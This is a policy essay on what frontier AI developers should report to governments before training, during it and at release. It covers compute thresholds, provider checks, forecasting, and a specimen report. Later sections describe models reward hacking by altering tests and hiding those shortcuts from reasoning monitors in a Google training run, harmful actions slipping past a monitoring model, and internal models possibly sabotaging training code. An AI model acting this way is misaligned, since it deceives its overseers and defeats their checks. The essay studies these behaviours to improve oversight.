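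The example run's cluster peaks at 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a quarter of the order's cluster threshold. Reaching that threshold would take 100,000 of the same chips. At 40% utilisation, however, the example cluster can do 10²⁶ operations in 116 days, enough to reach the order's threshold for reporting a model. Heim and colleagues accepted that the cluster threshold would miss some sites capable of frontier training, but expected it to identify the main companies. A government would have to lower the cluster threshold to about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s to include every cluster that could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

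### Rented clusters and multiple sites

A developer that rents chips knows how many it has and for how long, but the provider may not tell it the capacity of the whole cluster or where the power comes from. A government could let the provider report those details directly to officials.

The proposed American rule applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster. This clearly covered a provider that built one, but less clearly a developer that rented the whole cluster for two years. Two reports on the same cluster would do little harm, but there is a greater risk that neither company will report because each assumes the other will. It would be simpler to have the owner report the cluster and the developer report the training run.

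A run may also use several sites. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large system required chips in one place, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, listed distributed training among the main threats to compute-based regulation. Reinforcement learning makes a run easier to divide, because chips generating answers need to communicate less with each other than chips updating the weights. Belfield's list suits these runs because it includes the location, owner and capacity of each cluster. Officials would also need to know which part of the run happens at each site, and when. Even a site that only generates answers has to be secure, because it needs a copy of the model.

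If the data centre is abroad, at least two governments have an interest in the report. In separate work on domestic regulation, Belfield proposed that a country should regulate frontier models trained on its territory and those trained abroad by companies headquartered in that country. The American rule would have covered companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. But it didn't mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under another country's law, so an American developer might have avoided reporting a cluster by having a foreign subsidiary own the site.

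The country hosting the data centre might not receive a report at all. Belfield's paper on what to share before training suggested giving sensitive details to trusted bodies such as a company's home government. If an American company trained a model in Britain and reported only to the US government, British officials would depend on that government to tell them about it. If both countries had reporting laws, the laws might conflict. Heim and colleagues give the example of data that American companies stored abroad, which US police had trouble obtaining until Congress passed a law on the subject in 2018.

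A developer may move a training run partway through, perhaps because of a power shortage or because a newer cluster becomes available. It can save a checkpoint, copy it to the new site and continue training there. The new site may have a different owner or provider, or be in a different country, and the move creates another copy of the weights to protect.

The UK government asked developers to report significant changes to a model, its risk profile or the development plan during training, but didn't say whether a new site would count. The American timetable might have been too slow, because a company that unexpectedly moved a run on 16 April could have waited until the next quarterly notice, on 15 July, to report it. An 83-day run that began on the day of the move would have finished a week before that notice. Requiring notice before the developer copies any weights to a new site, with an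 exception for emergencies, would be clearer.

### The dispute over disclosing the location

Companies have security and commercial reasons to keep a training run's location private. An attacker who knows where a developer is training its next model knows which buildings, staff and power lines to target. Competitors could use details of the site, its power supply and its capacity to estimate the developer's costs.

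Belfield took both concerns seriously but thought that secrecy would become harder as clusters grew. Belfield argued that a one-gigawatt site makes economic sense only for frontier training, because it is too big to be the best way of running finished models for customers. Outsiders can also see power plants and gas turbines in satellite images. Where full disclosure would still increase the risk, Belfield suggested giving the details only to trusted bodies such as the home government.

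The argument from visibility is fairly strong for the largest sites but weaker for smaller ones. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a gigawatt would supply about 700,000 chips, 28 times as many as in the example run. That run's 35-megawatt cluster could occupy part of an ordinary data centre, and nobody could identify it from a satellite image. Even at a gigawatt site, an observer can't see which model the company is training or when it will finish, so a public report that linked a particular run to an address would still help an attacker.

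Sharing the location only with government answers most of this objection. Security agencies can't help protect a site they don't know about, and the developer's competitors would learn nothing unless the report leaked. The American rule would have required the Commerce Department to keep companies' answers confidential. The public could still know the country, the main energy source and perhaps a rough capacity, which would be enough to debate emissions without identifying the building.

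### Reports from compute providers

If a developer decides not to report a run, officials may never find out from the developer. They might find out from the company that rents it the chips. Heim and colleagues proposed making compute providers intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks help governments to detect money laundering. Providers would have four roles:

- securing their data centres against theft and attack
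- keeping records of who uses large amounts of compute
- verifying customers' identities and what they say about their work
- enforcing the rules, if necessary by cutting off access

Under this plan, providers would keep most of their records private and hand them over only when the law required it, but governments could require them to report large training runs without being asked. A provider could also refuse to supply the chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government, which would give developers a strong reason to report on time.

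Providers already have much of the information they need. The provider in the example run knows that it rented out 25,000 chips for 2,000 hours. In that time, the chips could do 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or 7.2 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation. The provider can calculate the full-speed figure as an upper limit without looking at the customer's code or data, and can see that the customer might have exceeded 10²⁶. It would have to ask the customer about the work, or measure how hard the chips were running, to find out whether the customer did exceed it.

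A customer could try to avoid this by using several providers. The example run uses 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. If the developer used one provider for pre-training and another for post-training, the providers would see 7.2 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both below the threshold. Ansari explains that Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested that providers set warnings at fractions of the threshold. The pre-training would have triggered a warning set at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to record both the total compute a customer used and how fast they used it, and to share information with each other while protecting customers' privacy.

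Developers that own their chips are harder to deal with. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover internal use, so that a company couldn't escape them by claiming to have no customers. But a company that reports on itself provides no independent check. Close partners pose a similar problem, since both make money when the model succeeds. Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in these cases, naming Google's own data centres and the ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They suggested more outside scrutiny and a scheme for whistleblowers. Reporting by providers therefore seems most useful for finding newcomers and foreign customers, and least useful for the largest developers.

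### Know-your-customer rules

Banks must verify their customers' identities under "know-your-customer" rules, and several researchers want similar rules for compute providers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) went further than most, proposing that providers log all use and deny unverified customers compute above a set threshold.

Biden's order was narrower. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to supply the same information and verify customers' names, addresses and means of payment.

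Until the department chose its own definition, a run counted only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the order's size test. A foreign customer could therefore have completed the example run, at 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, without triggering a report, because the cluster was too small. The checks didn't cover American customers, but Heim and colleagues wanted them to, since a dangerous model could come from a domestic developer too.

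Privacy is a common objection to these checks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank's view that they are incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. Heim and colleagues replied that frontier training involves a few large companies, and that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. Their reply is convincing for a rule limited to very large training runs, but not for one that makes providers identify every foreign customer. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise notes that training customers are usually large and identifiable and run long jobs, whereas checks on the use of finished models would have to handle huge numbers of small requests.

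Customers might also move to countries with laxer rules. Heim and colleagues therefore favoured international standards, possibly giving countries that adopted them access to advanced chips as a reward. Countries that want to attract data centres would have a reason not to adopt such standards.

Trump revoked the order, which removed the instruction to require these reports, and American efforts have since focused on China. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't interpret its export-control powers as covering cloud services. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent chips it can't buy.

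The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the US government extend export controls to remote use of American technology that could seriously threaten national security (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In September, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) still treated export controls on cloud access as only a possibility.

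Two members of the House introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, and *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes this reporting as voluntary. Neither bill targets training runs by American developers, so officials would still depend on those developers to report them.

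## What to report before training starts

A developer's chips and data centre already exist, but most of the other entries in a first report describe a model that nobody has trained yet, and a developer can easily fill them with statements that are useless to an official. In its 2023 paper, the UK government suggested six kinds of information, besides compute, that a developer could share before training. It didn't set a standard for the answers, so the right-hand column below combines advice from elsewhere in the paper with what an official would need to ask a sensible follow-up question.

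| Item | An empty answer | An adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | "A next-generation assistant" | Design, size, intended uses and users, and differences from the last model |
| Training data | "Public and licensed data" | Sources, amounts, filters and the findings of an audit |
| Evidence from small models | "Scaling is on trend" | Sizes tested, results, the forecast for the full run and its margin of error |
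| Risk assessment and mitigations | "We follow our safety framework" | Each main risk, the safeguards in place on day one and the risk that remains |
| People consulted | "We work with leading experts" | Who they were, what they saw and what changed as a result |
| Evaluation plans and predicted dangerous capabilities | "We will test extensively" | Named tests, dates, expected scores and the score that would stop the run |

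### The model, its data and the people consulted

The government asked for only a high-level description of the model. Officials can learn little about a model's danger from its intended use, because a model that helps programmers find bugs can help criminals find them too. A comparison with the developer's previous model is more useful. Officials can start from what they know about the old model if the new one has the same design and twice as many parameters, but that evidence is less relevant if the developer has changed the design.

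The description of the data matters more before training than it will later, because the developer can't yet observe how the model behaves. The government advised developers to audit their data before training on it, looking at where it came from and whether it included private information, misinformation or material that could help someone make weapons. Even a small percentage of the data can be a lot of text. If the developer of the example run reported that virology made up 0.1% of its 30 trillion tokens, that would be 30 billion tokens, or 300,000 books of 100,000 tokens each.

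A developer that filters out dangerous material should also report how well the filter works. For example, it could plant known papers on pathogens in the data and count how many the filter removes. The government warned that a model may still work out or discover what its developer left out, so even a perfect filter would not prove that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. The smaller datasets used in post-training have a disproportionate effect on behaviour, but a developer may not have chosen them yet. It can reasonably report these as "not yet decided", as long as it fills in the entry later.

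The government asked which experts and affected groups, "if any", had helped design the project and assess its risks. A developer can therefore answer "none", which is more informative than a vague statement about partners. The government had in mind people such as biosecurity specialists, who might spot dangerous material in the data that others would miss. A specialist who saw only a two-page summary couldn't have done that, so officials need to know what the developer showed each person.

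### Evaluation plans

The government's examples of dangerous capabilities include hacking, deception and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. It also wanted developers to test for control problems, such as a model copying itself to other computers. Developers' safety frameworks define some of these risks more precisely. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use such weapons. To test for this, a developer can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare how many in each group succeed.

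A test like that needs volunteers, supervisors and perhaps a laboratory, so a developer that hasn't arranged it before training may not have time afterwards.

Some testing plans fail because the tests are too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the previous model scored 95% on a hacking test, a score of 98% will reveal little about the new model. Officials could ask for the previous model's score on every planned test, which the developer can copy from its records.

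### Forecasting loss from small models

Developers train small models before a large run anyway, for instance to choose the best mix of data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes this practice as ubiquitous. The quantity they can forecast best is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. Among models trained in the same way, loss usually falls along a smooth curve:

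L = E + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the value that the loss would not fall below however much compute was used. The developer finds E, a and b by fitting the curve to results from its small models.

Suppose the developer of the example run trains three small models, using a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP it plans for pre-training. Their losses are 2.000, 1.920 and 1.856. These fit a curve with a floor of 1.60, and the part above the floor shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute, from 0.400 to 0.320 to 0.256. Two more tenfold increases reach the compute of the full run and shrink that part to 0.164, so the forecast loss is 1.76. Together, the three small models use about 1% of the full run's compute. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than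 a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Nobody can observe the floor directly. Larsen and colleagues list this among four weaknesses that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged when proposing loss as a shared measure. Uncertainty about the floor has little effect on a single forecast. If the middle model's loss had been 1.922 instead of 1.920, the fitted floor would drop to about 1.5, but the forecast would move only from 1.76 to 1.75.

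Loss per token depends partly on how a developer splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another's splits it into 1,600 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. The total loss is 1,040 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well. A report should therefore give the loss for a whole passage or per character.

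### Forecasting capabilities

Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but officials need something more specific, such as whether the model will be able to break into a power company's network. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expected "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss on its own test fell to about 0.68 to 0.70. He also wrote "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and added that developers might not be testing for them yet. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, who said more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

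A developer can instead test smaller models for the dangerous capability itself and extrapolate from their scores. The UK government recommended that developers evaluate earlier or similar models to learn how dangerous capabilities grow with size. This works only if the small models do better than chance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25%, so if three small models score 25%, 24% and 26%, there is no trend to extrapolate. *Signal and Noise* notes that on some benchmarks, only models trained with a lot of compute do better than chance.

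Rare successes might give an earlier sign. A small model that fails a hacking task 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly 3%. Even at 0.1%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to predict a model's behaviour over a huge number of attempts from a much smaller sample, partly by devoting more of the test attempts to harder problems. Developers could use these methods to find a weak ability in a model they already have, but they would still have to guess how fast it would grow in a larger one.

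Lower loss doesn't even guarantee more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. This is because loss also depends on how confident a model is in its answers. Suppose two models choose between two possible answers. One gives its choice a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time, for an average loss of 0.50. The other is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99%. Its average loss is 0.70 because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss.

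Post-training causes larger errors. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A government that relied on loss forecasts would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. In the example run, post-training takes 31% of the compute, so the developer should at least try its planned post-training on the small models before forecasting what the large one will do.

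Another approach is to extend a trend over time, as Epoch AI does with its index of model capabilities. It calls the result a "naive forecast". Such a forecast can be far too low if progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were on the rise. Extending the earlier trend for the next two years would have predicted little more than half of the improvement that followed.

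Companies' progress also speeds up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. An industry-wide trend can therefore mislead officials about one company's next model. Loss trends can also break, as Cotra and Denain found happened with OpenAI's trend in early 2026. Some of that change might have been predictable from a curve fitted to small models trained with the newest methods, but not from a line through older models.

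A careful developer would predict a narrow range for loss and a wide range for each dangerous capability it has already seen in smaller models. It would also say that other capabilities may appear.

### Justifying the run

That uncertainty makes it especially hard to justify starting the run. The UK government asked for an overall assessment of why the run was "sufficiently low-risk to execute", but didn't define an acceptable level of risk, so the developer has to take one from its own safety policy and argue that the run stays within it.

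The developer has to deal with what could go wrong once the weights exist, such as theft, a leak or an accident during internal use. It doesn't yet have to show that the finished model will be safe to release. The developer can argue that the model won't be able to do anything very dangerous, or that even if the model can, it will be kept under sufficient control.

Suppose the developer of the example run treats a model as dangerous if it can solve 60% of a set of hard hacking tasks. Its last model solved 28%, and the developer forecasts that the new one will solve 45%, with a range of 30% to 65%. The developer can't rely on the model being too weak to be dangerous, because the range goes past 60%. It could still justify the run if it had already protected the weights as well as its policy requires for a dangerous model, and if it planned to test the model often enough during training to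 stop in time. The government suggested setting lower "buffer" thresholds for this purpose. With a buffer at 50%, the developer would pause and review its safeguards before the model reached 60%.

A developer might submit its safety findings on existing models instead. Anthropic's revised safety policy requires it to write Risk Reports with detailed information on the safety of its models at the time of publication. A Risk Report would be a good starting point for a justification because it analyses how a model might cause harm. But it covers existing models, so the developer would still need to explain why a larger one wouldn't change the conclusion.

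Larsen and colleagues think that a promise to write a viable safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) is easier to game than a limit on loss, because loss is at least a concrete number. Developers can reduce this problem by committing in advance to stop the run if they see certain results. The UK government similarly advises that risk thresholds be specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one.

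Belfield expected governments to demand more over time. At first, companies would only give notice of a planned run. Later they might have to submit a safety case, as nuclear power plant operators do, and outside assessors could comment on it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run before it started, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

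The nuclear comparison is more useful for the form of the argument than for the evidence. If approval depended on a capability forecast, officials would often have to decide on evidence that the developer didn't trust much. The stronger reason to ask for a justification before training starts is that it makes the developer commit to security measures and stopping points while it can still change them.

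### The GovAI proposal

Mulani and Whittlestone's earlier proposal didn't ask for a justification, only for a description of the planned model and its tests.

They based it on three rounds of interviews, with policy researchers, officials from bodies such as the Foreign Office and the competition regulator, and company staff. They didn't publish how many people they interviewed or where the groups disagreed, so it is hard to tell how much support the idea had inside the companies.

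The result was a voluntary pilot in which developers would complete a single report in four stages. Besides the hardware and compute, it would cover:

- the model's intended uses and its expected performance on them
- every evaluation the developer had run, with the results
- the size of the testing effort, who took part and what safeguards they used

Asking for every evaluation was sensible, because a developer that could choose which results to report could leave out the worrying ones.

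A policy manager and two technical experts would run the programme, with the experts possibly on loan from other organisations. They would turn the reports into advice for standards bodies, regulators and national security advisers, and outside researchers could comment on the recommendations. If five developers each carried out two training runs a year and submitted four versions of each report, the team would receive 40 documents a year, or fewer than one a week. Three people could read these and ask for missing facts. They would probably struggle to assess ten safety justifications as well, so the UK government's later list would need a larger team.

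Mulani and Whittlestone also wanted officials to have access to the finished model shortly before release, to supplement the report. In the example run, that model wouldn't exist until about four months after training began. But they accepted that officials might learn things from using the model that they couldn't learn from any report.

### Dates, security, monitoring and evaluators

Belfield's 2025 list for the companies that made the Seoul commitments has much in common with the UK list. It mainly adds the expected start and end dates, the security measures, the plan for monitoring the run, and the time and resources available to evaluators.

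The training dates let a body such as AISI keep staff free for when training ends. Officials can also compare the dates with the compute, dataset size and expected capabilities, since all four should be roughly in proportion. If they aren't, Belfield suggests asking further questions.

A developer could state which of five security levels it meets on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Officials can see where a company may need help from a stated level, but not from a phrase like "industry-leading security".

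Belfield wanted a monitoring plan because even good forecasts can miss surprises during training. A useful plan would specify what the developer will measure, how often, and who can stop the run. Recent work suggests that some surprises have warning signs inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small open models, to see when the models learned to continue repeated sequences. After about a billion training tokens, the models could barely continue them, but a component known to develop before the ability was already about ten times as strong as its baseline. The ability had appeared abruptly by the next checkpoint.

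This is encouraging, but researchers already knew what to look for, and copying a sequence is much simpler than hacking. The smallest model also lost part of the ability later in training, so a plan that relied on one checkpoint could miss an ability that other checkpoints would reveal.

The UK government asked about the time and resources spent on evaluation only at release, whereas Belfield proposed asking before training. The developer would name the internal teams and outside bodies that would test the model, and say how much support and how many weeks they would have. If an outside group had only one week, there would still be time to object and change the plan. Belfield also hoped that companies would compete to offer better tests, such as trials that compare people working with and without the model. These trials produce stronger evidence than automated tests but can cost more and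 take longer.

### A specimen report

The table shows a possible short first report for the example run, with invented details where earlier calculations don't supply them. The developer submits it on 29 January 2027. "Firm" means the developer already knows or has decided the answer, and "forecast" means the answer could turn out to be wrong even if everyone follows the plan.

| Entry | Answer | Status |
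|---|---|---|
| Model | Dense, 400 billion parameters; general assistant; same design as the last model but twice the size | Firm |
| Pre-training data | 30 trillion tokens: 65% web pages, 25% code, 10% books and papers; no biological sequences | Firm |
| Data filter | Removed 96% of a planted sample of papers on pathogens | Firm |
| Post-training data | Not yet decided | To follow |
| Hardware | 25,000 rented chips at one site; address and provider supplied separately | Firm |
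| Start of training | 1 March 2027 | Firm |
| End of training | Pre-training 23 May, post-training 29 June | Forecast |
| Expected compute | 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, 3.2 × 10²⁵ for post-training | Forecast |
| Maximum compute | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Firm |
| Pretraining loss | 1.76 (range 1.74 to 1.79) on a named test set | Forecast |
| Hard hacking tasks solved | 45% (range 30% to 65%); last model 28% | Forecast |
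| Help with biological weapons | Probably below the company's threshold; small models too weak to extrapolate | Forecast |
| Security | RAND level 3, confirmed by an outside test in December | Firm |
| People consulted | Four biosecurity specialists, who saw samples of the data; the company removed two sources as a result | Firm |
| Monitoring | Tests after each quarter of pre-training and every week of post-training; pause if the hacking score reaches 50% | Firm |
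| Evaluators | Two internal teams of six; one outside body with six weeks from 29 June | Firm |
| Justification | The hacking score may pass the 60% danger threshold, but security already meets the standard for that level | Judgement, based partly on forecasts |

Some entries presented as firm depend on forecasts. If the chips achieve 35% utilisation instead of 40%, pre-training will take 95 days and end on 4 June, and the outside evaluators will have to start late or work faster. An official could ask whether the evaluators' six weeks would move with the end date.

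The entry on biological weapons is the weakest, because no measurement supports the word "probably". It is still better than a confident statement, since an official can see that the developer has no evidence from small models and can ask for an earlier test during the run. An official should also notice that the justification mentions hacking but not biology.

### Burden and deterrence

Belfield responds to complaints about paperwork by arguing that companies already have all this information, and that writing it down would cost a small fraction of what a frontier run does. This is plainly right for most of the entries that aren't forecasts. It may be too optimistic about the forecasts, because a company that had never tested its small models for hacking ability would have to start. But the Seoul companies have already agreed to do most of this extra work.

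Some of the industry's own proposals are also demanding. Amodei wants developers to publish regular risk reports, each reviewed by at least one independent evaluator. Mulani and Whittlestone worried more about duplication, and wanted companies to report to a single body so that several parts of government didn't send them the same questions.

A harder problem is that a developer might avoid any test whose result it would have to report. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest offering developers assurances, possibly including protection from liability, but these would need limits. Suppose a developer reports that a small model was unexpectedly good at hacking, then trains the large one without improving the company's security, and someone steals the weights. A government could promise not to penalise the company for disclosing the result but still hold it responsible for ignoring the result.

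Belfield's questions about evaluators would also discourage companies from avoiding tests. A company that had hired no outside testers, or had given them too little time, would have to say so before training, and officials could ask why. A form could do the same for individual tests by listing the main dangerous capabilities and requiring the developer to write "not tested" beside any it had skipped.

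## What to report during training, at release and afterwards

A first report starts to go out of date as soon as training begins. In the specimen report, the developer forecast a hacking score of 45% and expected to finish on 29 June 2027. By July it will know whether each forecast was right. The UK government therefore suggested that developers update their reports during training, give a fuller account at release, and report incidents whenever they happen.

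### Updates during training

The UK list has three kinds of update:

- progress at each evaluation checkpoint, and any significant change to the development plan
- evaluation results, including any dangerous capabilities that have emerged and whether the developer expected them
- changes in the surrounding risks, for example because someone has published another AI tool that the model could interact with

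The monitoring plan in the specimen report would produce about nine checkpoint updates in four months. Most could be a few lines long, giving the compute used so far, the latest loss and test scores, and the expected end date.

Officials need a developer's earlier forecast to tell whether the developer expected a capability. A hacking score of 45% would match the forecast in the specimen report, but a score of 70% would not, nor would an ability the developer never listed, such as recognising when someone is testing the model.

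The risk a model poses can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose that in May another company publishes a free program that lets any model operate professional hacking software. The example model might solve 52% of the hard hacking tasks with the program, compared with 38% without it. Security agencies may hear of such tools before the developer does, so it would help if they warned developers as well as receiving their reports.

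The EU's code of practice requires less during training. Developers that sign it test their models at trigger points they choose, such as set amounts of compute, but they don't have to send the European Commission's AI Office their main safety report until the model goes on the market.

### Deciding whether a change is significant

The UK government didn't define a "significant" change. Developers have a reason to call a change minor, because reporting it might prompt awkward questions in the middle of an expensive run.

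A change is significant if it makes a firm entry in the first report untrue, puts a result outside that report's forecast range, or weakens its justification for the run. This test is fairly objective, and the table shows how it applies to the specimen report.

| Event | Significant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation slips from 40% to 39% | No | Pre-training ends two days late |
| Forecast loss moves from 1.76 to 1.77 | No | Still within the stated range |
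| The developer adds protein sequences to the data | Yes | The first report said there were none |
| Planned compute rises to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | The stated maximum was 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| The outside evaluators get four weeks, not six | Yes | Officials will have less evidence before release |
| The hacking score reaches 50% | Yes | The developer said it would pause at this score |

Chance affects test scores. If the hacking test has 100 tasks, a model that can solve 45% of such tasks will score 50% or more nearly one time in five. The developer should report such a score anyway, since a false alarm does very little harm, and then repeat the test. It should report every attempt, because otherwise it could keep testing until the score fell below 50% and report only that score.

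The UK list has separate reporting steps for a model that reaches one of the developer's own risk thresholds. The developer would tell the government immediately and say what safeguards it proposed. It would report again before release, after adding the safeguards and reassessing the remaining risk.

### Google's accidental penalty

An error's significance is harder to judge when the error affects how a developer monitors its model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task. For example, a model might alter a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

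*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning in one training run. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, but also by no longer mentioning the ones it takes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a run in which terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. In the same run, the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

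Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start of training and didn't mention 112 of them. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, it would take 1,260 in the same batch at the end and not mention 459. Hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but a developer that monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The penalty was probably responsible, because in a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning from the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout.

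This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so Google would not have had to include it in an update on Gemini 4 Argon under the UK list. It would fit better under the UK government's separate suggestion that developers share general lessons about managing risk, because other companies could easily make the same mistake.

The same error in a frontier run would be significant, even if every test score stayed within its forecast range, because officials could no longer rely on the developer's reading of the model's reasoning. Suppose the developer of the example run makes this mistake during post-training and finds it two weeks later. Returning to the last unaffected checkpoint would mean discarding about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a third of the planned post-training, so the developer might prefer to carry on. In its update, the developer should state how much training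 the error affected, whether it returned to the checkpoint, and how it will detect hidden shortcuts from now on.

### Why internal deployment needs its own report

A company can start using a model before it has finished training it. Anthropic's staff, for instance, used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Officials would learn from training updates how capable such a model was, but not how the company was using it. A report at release would come too late, and would miss internal work unrelated to the released model.

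How a company uses a model can matter a great deal, because a model that helps with AI research may write the code or generate the data for the next one. If the model had harmful goals, or if an attacker had tampered with it, it could plant flaws in that code or corrupt the data. The developer could then accurately report the next model's chips, compute and training dates without knowing about the problem.

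Charnock and colleagues want reports on every model a company uses for "privileged tasks", which include AI research, safety testing and maintaining the company's core computing systems. Their definition covers models the public can also use, whereas Kwon and Casper's covers only models a company keeps to itself. The broader definition seems better for this purpose, because a model used inside the company may have access to training code that customers' copies could not reach.

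They sort the disclosures into four categories. The answers in the right-hand column are invented, for the developer of the example run.

| Category | What to disclose | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public models, its scores on AI research tasks, and its share of internal computing | Unreleased; twice the size of our public model; solves 45% of hard hacking tasks, against 28% |
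| Usage | Its tasks, how long it works without human direction, and how much of its work people review | Writes training code for up to six hours at a time; engineers review 40% of its changes |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, limits on the model, and attempts to defeat them | A second model checks each action; in a trial, 3 of 50 harmful actions got past it |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company responds to bad behaviour | 600 staff have access; no use of customer data; the security team can cut off access at any hour |

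If a company can't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four items: the worrying behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, how the model's abilities differ from those of public models, the safeguards, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. The last is especially useful because officials can track this number over time. If the example model makes 1,000 changes a week and the proportion engineers review falls from 40% to 10%, the number entering the training code without a human check rises from 600 to 900.

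Companies have reasonable objections. Reporting how much computing goes to internal models could reveal research strategy, and competitors that saw a sharp rise might speed up their own research. A duty to publish could also discourage companies from looking for problems, much as a duty to report test results could. To address most of these concerns, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a short summary and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They accept that this protects secrets better than reputations, because a regulator may still think less of a company after reading the details.

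### California's summaries of internal risk

SB 53 requires large developers to provide quarterly summaries of internal risk, which are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish the assessments behind these summaries, but legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. New York's law will also require confidential quarterly summaries.

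SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary should contain. A developer could describe each model, its access and its safeguards, or write only that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable. California could use the four categories as a template without changing the law, although it might not be able to make companies follow the template.

The three-month gap between summaries is also a problem. Suppose the developer of the example run sends California a summary on 31 May 2027 and starts using the new model internally the next day, during post-training. The next summary is due at the end of August. If the outside evaluators finish on 10 August and the developer releases the model that week, the public will hear of the model before California receives a summary that covers its internal use.

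Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They leave "significant" for others to define, but discuss a suggestion that a developer should update its report when something undermines its published safety case. Under that test, the developer could send a short confirmation when little had changed and a full report after a large jump in ability. They would still require the developer to report any new privileged use, even if it thought its existing safety case covered the risk. This exception seems right, since the developer could be wrong about what its safety case covers.

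### What release reports contain

By release, the developer has a finished model and can replace most of its forecasts with results. The UK list for this stage is the longest of the three. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice complete a Model Documentation Form, which is a technical record of how they built the model. If the model poses systemic risk, they also complete a Safety and Security Model Report, which explains why they consider that risk acceptable. California's equivalent is SB 53's transparency report.

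| | UK list | EU documentation form | EU model report | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | No |
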